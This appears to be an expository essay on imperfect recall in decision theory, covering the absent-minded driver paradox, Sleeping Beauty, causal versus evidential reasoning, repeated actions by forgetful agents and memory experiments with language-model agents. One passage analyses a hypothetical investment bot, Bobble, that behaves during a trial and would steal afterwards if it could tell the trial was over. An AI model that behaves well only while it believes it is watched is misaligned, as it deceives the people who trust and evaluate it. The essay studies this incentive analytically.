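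Chance can make memory just as valuable to an agent that always knows where it is in the game. Dory sees chance pick one of *n* options and has to copy it twice, but she forgets the option after copying it once. She would always succeed if she remembered it, but her probability of success is only 1/*n* because she forgets. The value of recall is therefore *n*, which is also the upper bound for a tree with a single chance move of *n* outcomes and no absent-mindedness. When a tree has both chance and absent-mindedness, the upper bound is the product of the two separate bounds.

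These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to each of the driver's payoffs would change none of his choices, but it would reduce his value of recall from 3 to about 1.24. The difference between his expected payoffs with and without recall is 8/3 on either scale, and it is a better guide to how much he should give up for a notebook.

An agent often has room for only part of what it would like to remember. Berker and colleagues ask which information sets an agent should split if it can make only a fixed number of splits, where each split lets it tell apart some situations it would otherwise confuse. Choosing the best splits is NP-hard, even if the value of the best plan for any tree can be found instantly. A harness that must decide which details to keep faces a similar choice and usually has little time to make it.

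More memory can't hurt an agent that acts alone and always follows its best plan, since it can ignore whatever it remembers. But a real agent may settle for a plan that it can't improve by changing one decision at a time, and then perfect recall can leave it with a much worse plan. Language models tend to reason less well as their contexts grow, so they may be unable to ignore the extra text. Forgetting can also free up computation. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em were designed to drop unimportant details of earlier play, which let them model the current situation more precisely.

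In games with other players, perfect recall can hurt everyone, including the player who gains it. Berker and colleagues imagine Alice deciding whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it behaves, it receives her money, multiplies it, and can then either cooperate or steal everything. A Bobble that can't tell whether the trial is over does best to behave both times, because cheating would probably get it caught in the trial. Alice can predict this, so she invests and both of them profit. A Bobble with perfect recall would behave during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice can predict that too, so she doesn't invest, and both end up with less. With suitable payoffs, each can lose an arbitrarily large share of what they would have had.

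## Whether to keep to the plan at the moment of acting

At the bar, the absent-minded driver's best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, for an expected payoff of 4/3. When he was limited to pure plans, his plan stopped looking good as soon as he reached an intersection. Randomising raises his payoff but doesn't solve this problem. Whether he should keep to the plan depends on where he thinks he is and how much of his behaviour he is choosing when he decides. Theorists have disagreed about both since 1997.

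### The driver reconsiders

Suppose the driver is following his best plan and sees an intersection. Every trip takes him to the first intersection, but only two in three take him to the second, so over many trips he makes three visits to the first for every two to the second. Piccione and Rubinstein use these frequencies as his self-locating beliefs, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection and 2/5 to being at the second.

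He considers switching to some other probability *p* of continuing, and assumes that he would use it here and at any intersection still to come. If this is the first intersection, the whole trip lies ahead of him and is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If it is the second, he can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is therefore

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = (8 + 6*p* − 9*p*²)/5.

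Switching from *p* = 2/3 to *p* = 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5, the most he can get. So he seems to have a reason to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet if he did so at every intersection, his average payoff per trip would fall from 4/3 to 1, the same as if he never exited.

Nor would he be satisfied with the new rule. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 reaches the second intersection on only one trip in three, so he should be 3/4 sure that he is at the first, and then *p* = 1/2 looks best. To find a rule that he would not want to change, let α be his probability of being at the first intersection. The payoff

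α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*)

is highest when *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), and his beliefs fit his rule when α = 1/(1 + *p*). Combining the two equations gives

*p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6, so *p* = 4/9.

The only rule that survives his own review is therefore to exit with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches, no other plan for the rest of the run has a higher expected payoff. With perfect recall, the time-consistent plans are exactly the best plans. For the driver, the only time-consistent plan is worth

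4 × 4/9 − 3 × (4/9)² = 32/27,

or about 1.19 at the bar, which is less than 4/3.

The result changes if he assumes that he is choosing only what to do now, and that he will follow the original plan if he comes to another intersection. Exiting is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues from the first intersection, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and go on to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

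3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two actions are equally good, so he loses nothing by letting the planned lottery choose between them.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this the modified multiself approach. Economists had long analysed people whose tastes change by treating a person as a series of selves, each choosing for itself. Here, the driver at one intersection treats the driver at the other as a "twin-self" whose behaviour is already settled. They prove that the best plan always passes this test, in any decision problem with imperfect recall. The driver's algebra shows why. If he follows some rule *p* and has the matching beliefs, continuing beats exiting by

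(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*),

and 4 − 6*p* is the slope of his payoff curve at the bar. The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so the advantage of continuing is zero there too.

### Does he control the next intersection?

The two calculations use the same beliefs about where he is, but differ in the assumption about whether a change of mind now would carry over to the next intersection. Much of the 1997 symposium in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* was about this assumption.

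The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry defend the plan in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They accept that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that this produces any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that he can coordinate his two choices only in advance, at the bar. At an intersection he can determine only what he does there, but he knows that he will reason the same way at the other one. He should therefore look for a rule that he has no reason to break at one intersection if he follows it at the other, and *p* = 2/3 is the only such rule.

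Piccione and Rubinstein reply that these assumptions are plausible but that the decision tree doesn't require them. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off, with no bearing on what he will do at the next intersection, if the circumstances there will be identical. Aumann and colleagues had asked them for an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that the barber paradox has no such scenario either, since nobody can produce a barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves.

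The twin-self test also gives no answer when the driver can't randomise. Each pure plan again makes the other action look better, so neither passes, although always continuing is clearly the better plan when judged at the bar. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a decision problem unstable when deciding on one option makes another preferable. He retells the classic example in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*. Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. You are in Damascus and can flee to Aleppo, but whichever city you choose, your choice is evidence that you should have chosen the other.

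Gilboa's two agents give the twin-self test a more conventional basis. Chance decides which agent acts first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Suppose the other agent continues with probability *q*. Before either agent acts, a plan to exit is worth

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4*q* = 2*q*,

and a plan to continue is worth

1/2 × (4 − 3*q*) + 1/2 × *q* = 2 − *q*.

These are equal when *q* = 2/3. The belief of 3/5 also follows from ordinary probability theory. Beforehand, an agent has probability 1/2 of going first and probability 1/3 of going second after the other agent continues, so an agent who has to act is first with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. Gilboa concludes that theorists should always write decision problems this way, so that no information set contains two points on one path. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this rules out by definition the possibility that the driver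 controls what he does later. They also doubt that anyone on a highway thinks of himself as two people who are equally likely to go first.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives the agent a little more freedom. When it reconsiders its plan, it can change its present action and what it would do in situations the plan would never have led to. Everywhere else it should expect to follow the plan, because a later self that notices nothing unusual will assume the plan is still in force. Every best plan passes this test, but so do some poor ones. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an order might still get through to the later self, as on their battlefield.

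Halpern suggested that the driver reviews his plan only the first time he reaches an intersection. He then faces the same trip he considered at the bar, so *p* = 2/3 is still best. Piccione and Rubinstein offer a possible rationale: a driver who wanted to change his plan would do so at the first opportunity, so if he now wants to change it, he must be at the first intersection. But they are not convinced, because if he can learn where he is from wanting to change the plan, he should also learn something from being content with it, and a contented driver could be at either intersection.

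Barton Lipman argued against the idea that there is a single correct way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree. Lipman also described an approach in which the driver assumes that the rule he picks will apply now and at any later intersection, which leads him to exit with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a decision tree leaves out details that matter here, such as when the agent decides and whether it can revise its decisions. The paradox disappears once a theorist specifies these details, but theorists specify them in different ways.

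### When a change of mind lasts

Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which a change made at one intersection does last. A computer program works out the rational rule for the driver and applies it at each intersection. Before the program acts, he can type Y to accept its result, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some fixed probability from then on. Surprisingly, he can have reason to type N even though the original program is rational. Suppose it continues with probability 2/3, its replacement would continue with probability 1/3, and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing N is then worth 9/5 to him, and typing Y only 8/5. Typing Y is right for every possible replacement only if the original program continues with probability 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein add that one can easily devise another test that this rule fails.

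The example is less troubling once the decision tree includes the option of typing N. If he types N at the first intersection, the car arrives at the second with different software, so it carries a trace of what he did. The best plan for the new tree can be different too. If he types N with probability *r* whenever he has the choice, his expected payoff at the bar is

4/3 + *r*/3 − 2*r*²/3.

This is highest at *r* = 1/4, where it is 1.375, so he should replace the program one time in four. That is slightly better than never replacing it, while always replacing it would reduce his payoff to 1. So he has some reason to make a change that lasts, and he could have worked out how much while still at the bar.

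A coding agent has this kind of control over its later steps if it can edit a notes file that its harness loads into later contexts, but not if it only resolves to act differently from now on in text that the harness then deletes. An observer can tell which is the case by inspecting the harness, whereas the original story doesn't specify how the driver's change of mind would affect what happens at the next intersection.

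### Two rules for self-locating beliefs

So far the driver has based his beliefs on the share of visits, but he could form them another way. The best-known example of this choice is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart or remember an earlier one. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

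Under one rule, an agent's probability of being at a particular point is the expected number of visits to that point divided by the expected number of visits to the whole information set. Over many repetitions, a third of Beauty's awakenings follow heads, so her probability of heads is 1/3. Philosophers who give this answer are called thirders.

Under the other rule, the agent keeps the original odds among the runs that pass through the information set at least once, then splits each run's probability equally among its visits to the set. Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two awakenings after tails, which makes her a halfer.

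If the driver with *p* = 2/3 uses each intersection's share of visits as his probability of being there, he gives the first intersection 3/5. If he starts by assigning probabilities to runs, he gives 1/3 to a run that ends at the first exit and 2/3 to a run that reaches both intersections. He then splits that 2/3 equally between the two intersections, so his probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

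Piccione and Rubinstein found both rules reasonable but adopted the first. They noted that a bettor could exploit someone who used the second. The two rules can disagree only for absent-minded agents, which can visit an information set more than once in a run.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

The two sides of the dispute about the next intersection correspond to causal and evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. The driver's choice here doesn't cause him to choose the same way at the other intersection, so he holds his behaviour there fixed. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what he should expect if he learned that he was taking it. The driver's choice here is excellent evidence of his choice at the other intersection, so he assumes the two will match.

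The theories are best known for disagreeing about Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor has already filled a box according to what it expects you to choose. Yudkowsky's entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's case has no predictor, and that imperfect memory alone is enough to link the two decisions.

Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper on single-player games builds on work by Briggs and by Oesterheld and Conitzer that matches each decision theory with a belief rule. For each combination, the table gives the driver's stable value of *p* and its expected payoff as calculated at the bar.

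| | Beliefs by share of visits | Beliefs by run |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: he chooses only this action | *p* = 0.67, worth 1.33 | *p* = 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Evidential: he chooses the same rule for every visit | *p* = 0.53, worth 1.28 | *p* = 0.67, worth 1.33 |

The best plan is stable if he combines causal decision theory with visits, or evidential decision theory with runs. The causal case with visits is the calculation in which exiting and continuing were both worth 8/5. In the evidential case with runs, seeing an intersection doesn't rule out any trip, because every trip includes at least one. The possible trips therefore keep the probabilities they had at the bar, and his expected payoff for any rule is still 4*p* − 3*p*².

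The other two combinations go wrong in opposite directions. If he combines causal decision theory with beliefs by run, he is 2/3 sure that he is at the first intersection. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he is too keen to continue. If he combines evidential decision theory with visits, his beliefs shift with each rule he considers, and his expected payoff is

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*).

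This is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, so he exits too often. (The calculation that led to 5/9 also had him change his rule everywhere, but he held his beliefs fixed while he compared the alternatives.)

Schwarz's draft paper *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) argues that the paradox comes from counting visits and that halfers don't face it. Piccione and Rubinstein had written that the belief rule makes no difference to the paradox. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different calculations. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver fixes his probability of being at the first intersection and then varies his rule for acting. If he fixes it at the halfer's 2/3, he still wants to change the plan, this time to *p* = 5/12. Schwarz's driver recalculates all his beliefs for each rule for acting, including his beliefs about the coin.

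Suppose the driver is about to toss a coin that comes up "continue" with probability 2/3, and a passer-by tells him that he is at the first intersection. On Schwarz's version of halfing, he should now give "continue" a probability of only 1/2, although he knows the coin's bias and hasn't tossed it yet. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the belief rule. In any case, the driver's problem can't show that halfers are right, because a thirder who follows causal decision theory also keeps to the best plan.

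### Why the trip looks better from the road

Schwarz also objects that the causal calculation with visits gives the right rule but the wrong value for it. The plan was worth 4/3 at the bar, but the calculation values it at 8/5 at an intersection. Adam Grove and Halpern had raised the same puzzle at the symposium. At the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but once he reached an intersection, as he always knew he would, he would refuse it.

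The extra value comes from the possibility that he is already past the first exit. If he is at the first intersection, the plan is still worth 4/3. If he is at the second, he can no longer reach the disastrous area, and the plan is worth 2. Weighting these values by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 8/5.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, remove the driving decision to isolate this effect. A passenger is in a car that exits or continues at random, with equal chances, at each intersection. He can't tell the intersections apart. Someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so he would expect to lose $5. At an intersection, he gives probability 2/3 to being at the first, so his chance of winning is

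2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,

and he would expect to gain $3.33. He was certain to reach an intersection, so it seems that he should have wanted the ticket from the start.

This is because the number of tickets he buys depends on where the car exits. If he buys at an intersection, he buys at every intersection he reaches. Half the time the car leaves at the first exit and he loses $30. A quarter of the time it leaves at the second and he loses $60. In the remaining quarter, he has two winning tickets and gains $140. The average is a gain of $5, so he would have approved of this policy at the start. A ticket is worth buying only at the second intersection, but he can't buy there without also buying at the first. Aumann and colleagues give another example in which the passenger is merely forgetful, and his probability of winning is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

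This partly answers Schwarz's objection. A value of 8/5 is right for bets offered separately at each intersection, because a trip that passes both then counts twice. The driver gets his payoff only once per trip, so he shouldn't choose his rule by maximising a figure that counts some trips twice. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, similarly concludes that the driver's valuation of his plan changes on the road, but that this only appears to give him a reason to abandon it.

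### Why a stable rule may be a bad one

The best plan is always stable under both of the matching combinations, but a much worse rule can also be stable. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) consider a driver with three intersections who gets 6 if he exits at the third and nothing otherwise. Suppose his rule is to exit every time. When he sees an intersection, he knows it must be the first. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and still get nothing. Causal reasoning therefore gives him no reason to change, and he stays with a rule worth 0, even though continuing with probability 2/3 at each intersection would be worth 8/9.

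Evidential reasoning solves this driver's problem because he considers changing his behaviour at all three intersections together. But it doesn't help an agent whose decisions lie in different information sets. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time it makes the second. It gets 2 if it goes right both times, 1 if it goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. If it expects to go left at one decision, it should go left at the other, whichever decision theory it follows. This would be true even if the 2 were a million. Tewolde and colleagues, crediting Oesterheld and Conitzer, report that every best plan is stable under evidential decision theory with beliefs by run, and that every plan stable in that sense is also stable under causal decision theory with beliefs by visit. Neither statement holds in reverse.

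Stable rules have the advantage of being easier to find. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the modified multiself approach to several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. For a single agent, the stable causal rules are those for which no small adjustment brings a first-order gain in the payoff judged at the outset. Software can search for them by repeatedly adjusting the rule in the direction that raises this payoff fastest. An agent that improves its habits this way may therefore settle on a rule that looks right at every step but is far from the best plan.

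Schwarz raises a related difficulty for the twin-self test. If exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so is every lottery between them, and the driver is indifferent among all these options. The calculation gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3, so it is unclear how he can be sure that he would do so at the other intersection. The best answer seems to be that he knows what he planned at the bar. The test can therefore only confirm a plan that he already has.

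Schwarz's draft also mistakenly claims that no rule passes the test if the first exit leads to a motel worth 1. The best plan would then be to toss a fair coin at each intersection, and both actions would be worth 2, as Piccione and Rubinstein's proof implies.

### Choosing the policy as a whole

If the driver always ends up endorsing the plan he made at the bar, he might as well skip the test and follow the plan, either remembering it or working it out again at each intersection. Wei Dai (2009), in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't recommend this. Their test is more complicated, several rules can pass it even though only one is best, and none passes when the driver can't randomise.

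Wei Dai's alternative is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy by its expected payoff as calculated at the outset and doesn't revise that calculation later. The post represents the driver's problem as a short program that calls the same decision procedure once for each intersection, with a fresh random input each time, and then returns a payoff. The procedure computes which pattern of outputs gives the highest average payoff, and so returns "exit" for a third of its possible inputs. It doesn't need to estimate which call is the current one.

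The agent can still respond to what it observes, since a policy can prescribe a different action for each information set, but it doesn't use its self-locating beliefs to choose among policies. Wei Dai admits in the comments that this isn't very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. The driver has an opinion about where he is, and it seems strange for that opinion to play no part in his decision.

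The drawback of the policy view is clearest when only pure plans are allowed. Under that view, the driver should continue even though, by his own beliefs, exiting looks worth twice as much. The argument for accepting this is that he would earn nothing if he acted on those beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest a reason to distrust the calculation that favours exiting. Standard expected utility theory assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, but the driver can be at the second intersection only if he continued at the first. One way to resolve the paradox would be to stop requiring agents to maximise expected payoff when their beliefs depend on their own actions in this way.

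Tewolde and colleagues favour judging each choice an artificial agent makes by its effect on the payoff expected at the outset. They argue that an AI agent or a team should care about its overall performance, even if it can control only one step at a time, though they allow that people may care about how a decision affects their present selves. An agent that calculates from its present position also has to form beliefs about situations that its plan would never lead to, and theorists have no single way to assign those beliefs. Judging from the outset avoids this problem, because choices in those situations don't affect the expected payoff. Halpern and Pass likewise treat players with imperfect recall as choosing their strategies before the game starts and being committed to them.

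### What all sides accept

Nobody in this debate disputes that if the driver could bind himself at the bar, he should commit to continuing with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they call commitment to this plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The disagreement is over what he should do if he reconsiders on the road, and whether choosing differently then would be a mistake.

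The participants also agree that some details, such as what prompts the agent to reconsider and whether it remembers its plan, are crucial when recall is imperfect but make no difference when it is perfect. For example, the driver's belief of 3/5 depends on his knowing which rule he has been following. An ordinary decision tree doesn't show whether he knows this, but a richer model in Halpern's contribution to the symposium does.

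An agent that has forgotten its plan can often work it out again, but this is unreliable when two plans are equally good. Forgetful Bob, who submits a move in advance and confirms it on the day of the game, does equally well with heads both times or tails both times. If he works out a plan again each time, he might choose heads first and tails second, even if he reasons flawlessly. He needs a note of which plan he chose, or a habit of always breaking ties the same way.

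## When repeating an action is rational

The driver's calculation also works for an agent that may be doing a job for the second time. This section illustrates it with four cases that use made-up payoffs. In the first three, a server always calls an agent twice in one night about the same job. The agent can't tell the calls apart or remember whether it has already acted. At each call, the agent acts with probability *p*.

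### A backup needed at least once

In the first case, the agent has to back up a database before morning. Having a backup is worth 1, a second copy adds nothing, and each backup costs *c*. The expected payoff is

1 − (1 − *p*)² − 2*pc*,

which is highest when *p* = 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the agent should act with probability 0.8 at each call, for an expected payoff of 0.64. It would get 0.6 if it always acted and 0.8 if it could remember. Under this best plan it makes two backups on 64% of nights, one on 32% and none on 4%. Someone reading the log would find a redundant backup on most nights, though the agent is doing as well as it can.

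At any call, the agent should think it equally likely to be at the first or the second. (Every night has exactly two calls, so the two rules for self-locating beliefs agree.) With probability 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4, this is the second call and the job is already done. With the same probability, this is the first call and the agent will make a backup at the second. The probability that tonight's database depends on what the agent does now is therefore only 0.2. Acting is worth 0.2 × 1, which equals its cost, so the agent loses nothing by following the planned lottery. If the agent ignored the backup it might make later, it would value acting at 0.6 and wrongly conclude that it should always act.

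Each call matters less when there are more of them. If the server called ten times a night, an agent that always acted would give up 2 to gain 1. The best plan would be to act with probability 0.16 at each call, for an average net gain of about 0.51 a night. The agent would still repeat the action on about half of all nights.

### An invoice to pay exactly once

In the second case, the agent has to pay an invoice. Paying once is worth 1, while paying twice is as bad as not paying at all. Acting carries no penalty in itself. The agent succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1/2. It then pays once on half of all nights, twice on a quarter and not at all on a quarter. A pure rule always fails, because the agent pays at both calls or at neither. The script that raises a shop's prices by 5% poses the same problem, since running it twice raises them by 10.25%.

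One formula covers both jobs. If doing the job twice causes harm *h*, the expected payoff is

1 − (1 − *p*)² − 2*pc* − *p*²*h*,

and the best plan is *p* = (1 − *c*)/(1 + *h*), as long as acting costs less than the job is worth.

| Job | Cost *c* | Harm *h* | Best *p* | Not done | Done twice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and harmless to repeat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
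| Backup | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Invoice | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Payment that is much worse to repeat | 0 | 9 | 0.1 | 81% | 1% | 0.1 |

When a repeat is harmless, the agent should lean towards acting, because leaving the job undone is the worse mistake. As the harm from repeating grows, it should act less often, until it leaves the job undone on most nights. Both plans are the best available in their circumstances, though an observer might call the first wasteful and the second negligent.

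Better design can remove much of the problem. Many payment services ignore a second request that carries the same reference as the first, so a repeat does no harm. The agent has to take the reference from the invoice, since a new one made up at each call wouldn't match. Labelling each call as the first or second would help even more, because the agent could then act only at the first and do as well as if it remembered.

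### The general rule

At the best plan for these jobs, 1 − *p* = *c* + *ph* whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. The left side is the probability that the job won't get done at the other call, times the gain of 1. The right side is the cost of acting plus the expected harm of doing the job twice. More generally, an agent that may already have acted has reason to act if

(chance the action is still needed) × (gain) > (cost) + (chance of doing it twice) × (harm).

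An action is still needed if the job wasn't done earlier and won't be done later without it. If acting and not acting are equally good, the agent may do either, and can plan to choose at random.

The probabilities in the inequality depend on the agent's plan, so the inequality alone doesn't show that repeating an action is rational. The agent with the invoice should pay now if it expects never to pay at the other call, but not if it expects always to pay there. Repeating is therefore rational only if the best plan allows it and the inequality holds with the probabilities from that plan.

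A bad plan can also pass the test. Suppose a treatment works only if the agent gives the patient a dose at each of two calls. A cure adds 1 to the payoff, and each dose subtracts 0.2. An agent that expects to skip the other dose has no reason to give this one, so never giving a dose passes the test at both calls, even though it yields 0 and always giving one yields 0.6. Because the cure requires both doses, an agent that avoided repeating its action would be making a mistake.

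### What a look at the log is worth

In the third case, the agent can look at a reliable log before it decides, at a cost of *k* per look. If it checks at both calls and makes a backup only when there isn't one, it nets 0.8 − 2*k*. This beats acting blind, which yields 0.64, when *k* is below 0.08. (It can do slightly better by sometimes ignoring a call altogether, which raises the limit to about 0.084.)

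For the invoice, checking at both calls yields 1 − 2*k*, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. Checking is therefore better when *k* is below 0.25, a limit about three times as high as before. So an agent may be right to redo a backup without checking but wrong to pay an invoice without checking, even if its memory and *k* are the same in both cases. Forgetting doesn't excuse a harmful repeat that the agent could easily have ruled out.

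People often look things up again instead of memorising them. In the experiments reported in *Don't hide the instruction manual*, participants searched a display and could look back at a template of what they were searching for. They looked back often, especially when the search was hard. Some memorised only part of the template at a time and others double-checked it, and both habits improved their results.

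Some harnesses instead give the agent a general instruction not to repeat work. After compaction, *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compacted contexts, gives the model a summary, attributes the earlier work to "another agent", and asks the model to avoid duplicating it. As in Isbell's team, one member passes a message to the next. The instruction suits invoices better than backups, because an agent that obeys it will skip a harmless but necessary step if the summary wrongly implies that the step is done.

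### Searching without a list

In the fourth case, an agent is looking for a file that is equally likely to be in any of ten places. If it remembers where it has looked, it needs between one and ten looks, with an average of 5.5. If it remembers nothing, its best plan is to pick a place at random each time. Each look then succeeds with probability 1/10, so it needs ten looks on average. Before it finds the file, it has an even chance of visiting any given wrong place, so it visits 5.5 different places on average, and the other 4.5 looks are repeats. In 35% of searches, it still hasn't found the file after ten looks.

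The best random plan is less obvious when some places are likelier than others. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post, explains it with a cook who has lost their memory and is trying to find a particular recipe. If place *i* holds the target with probability *pᵢ* and the agent looks there with probability *qᵢ*, the average number of looks is

Σ *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*.

Suppose one of the ten places has probability 0.64 and each of the others 0.04. An agent that looks in each place in proportion to its probability needs ten looks on average, the same as if it chose uniformly at random, because it returns to the likeliest place too often when the file is somewhere else. The best plan is to look in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. The agent then picks the likeliest place 31% of the time and needs 6.76 looks on average. An agent with a list of the places it had already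 checked would start with the likeliest and need 2.8.

The result comes from Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, which applies it to security screening. If officers choose travellers for extra checks in proportion to how suspicious they seem, they keep checking the same innocent people.

Press also considers a searcher who may fail to recognise the target. Even an agent with a perfect memory should then look in some places more than once. Suppose that, in the example above, each look at the right place reveals the file only half the time. Every failed look at the favourite halves its weight, from 0.64 to 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and then 0.04, so the agent should look there four times before trying anywhere else. Similarly, a coding agent may be right to rerun a test that sometimes fails by chance, even when it can still see the first result.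 A repeat is therefore weak evidence of forgetting until the observer knows how reliable the first attempt was.

*Visual search has memory* (2001) used eye movements to test the theory that people searching a display don't keep track of where they have looked. If that were true, the chance of finding the target would be the same at every look, but it rose as the search went on. Many of the repeat looks went to the target, which suggests that people remembered which items they hadn't properly identified and went back to them.

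### Learning with very little memory

The searcher in the fourth case remembers nothing, but many agents can remember a little. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well such an agent can learn. The agent sees an endless series of random observations and has to decide which of two hypotheses is true. Its memory can hold only one of *m* values, which the agent updates after each observation by a fixed rule that may involve chance.

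Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, give a simple form of the result. The lowest error rate that the agent can guarantee, or at least approach, under both hypotheses is

1/(γ^((*m*−1)/2) + 1),

where γ measures how strongly single observations can distinguish the hypotheses. (It is the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest.) Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Then γ is 2.25. With two memory values the agent is wrong 40% of the time, however long it watches, so it does no better than someone who sees a single toss. With three values the error rate is 31%, and with ten it is 2.5%. An agent with unlimited memory could make it as small as it liked.

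The near-optimal rule for this coin works like a counter that goes up after heads and down after tails. The agent has its strongest evidence when the counter is at either end, so it should rarely leave that end. It moves back only if the next toss points the other way and a separate, low-probability random draw also succeeds. Adding this draw has the same effect as making the counter much longer.

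Randomising can save an agent memory, but how much it saves depends on the problem. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any memory size, there are problems on which every deterministic rule does barely better than guessing, while a randomised rule with only two memory states is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) proves that for any one problem, a deterministic rule can make up for the lack of randomisation with a fixed number of extra bits, which is a negligible share of a large memory. Randomising therefore probably helps an agent with an empty context much more than one with a long notes file.

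A clock can help even more. Berg and colleagues report that an agent that always knows how many observations it has seen can make its error rate arbitrarily small with only three memory values. They leave clocks out of their main analysis because storing the time also takes memory. But if a harness prints a step number in every context, the agent doesn't have to store the time itself.

In *Search Decisions with Limited Memory* (1991), the economist James Dow studied what a shopper looking for a low price should remember if they can remember past prices only by category. For example, suppose each of two shops is equally likely to charge any price from $0 to $100, and the shopper can go back to the first shop for free. The shopper pays $37.50 on average with no memory of the first price, and $33.33 with full memory. Remembering only whether the first price was below $50 lowers the average to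 $34.38, which achieves three quarters of the possible saving. This shopper will sometimes turn down $30 at the second shop and go back to pay $45 at the first. The choice is rational because someone who remembers only "below $50" should expect the first price to be $25 on average.

Dow also describes a shopper who has one bit of memory for two separate purchases and does best to use it all for one of them. This doesn't hold for every pair of jobs. An agent that has to make a backup and pay an invoice can do both at the first call and record "tonight's work is done". One bit is then enough for both jobs because the agent controls what the bit has to record, whereas the shopper doesn't control the prices.

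### Repeated searches by language-model agents

*The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to agents that search a body of text too large for their context. In its model, an agent chooses queries, reads the results and eventually answers. It scores 1 for a right answer, with a deduction for each query, so it should stop when the next query isn't worth the deduction. This is the general rule without the harm term. If the text and the search tool don't change, the same query returns the same passages, so repeating it makes sense only if the agent has lost those passages or failed to take in their contents.

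Kausik and colleagues tested how much agents depend on their memory by wiping it at every step, leaving only the question and the latest search result. They then added short running notes, which a separate call to the model updated after each search. The table gives results for questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. ReAct and IRCoT are harnesses that alternate reasoning with searching, and MemGPT lets the model edit its own memory.

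| Harness | Accuracy: normal | Wiped | Wiped, with notes | Average rounds: normal | Wiped | Wiped, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.6% | 12.2% | 36.8% | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| IRCoT | 14.4% | 9.0% | 25.9% | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| MemGPT | 31.4% | 30.6% | 34.4% | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

Without memory, all three searched more and answered less accurately. ReAct averaged 6.9 against a limit of seven rounds, so it nearly always searched until the harness stopped it. Each extra search might have looked worthwhile to an agent that couldn't see the earlier ones, but an agent that always plans to search again never stops on its own.

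The notes held only a handful of items, but on these questions they helped more than losing the history hurt. On questions about code, wiping IRCoT's memory even raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 31.7%. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may depend less on such notes.

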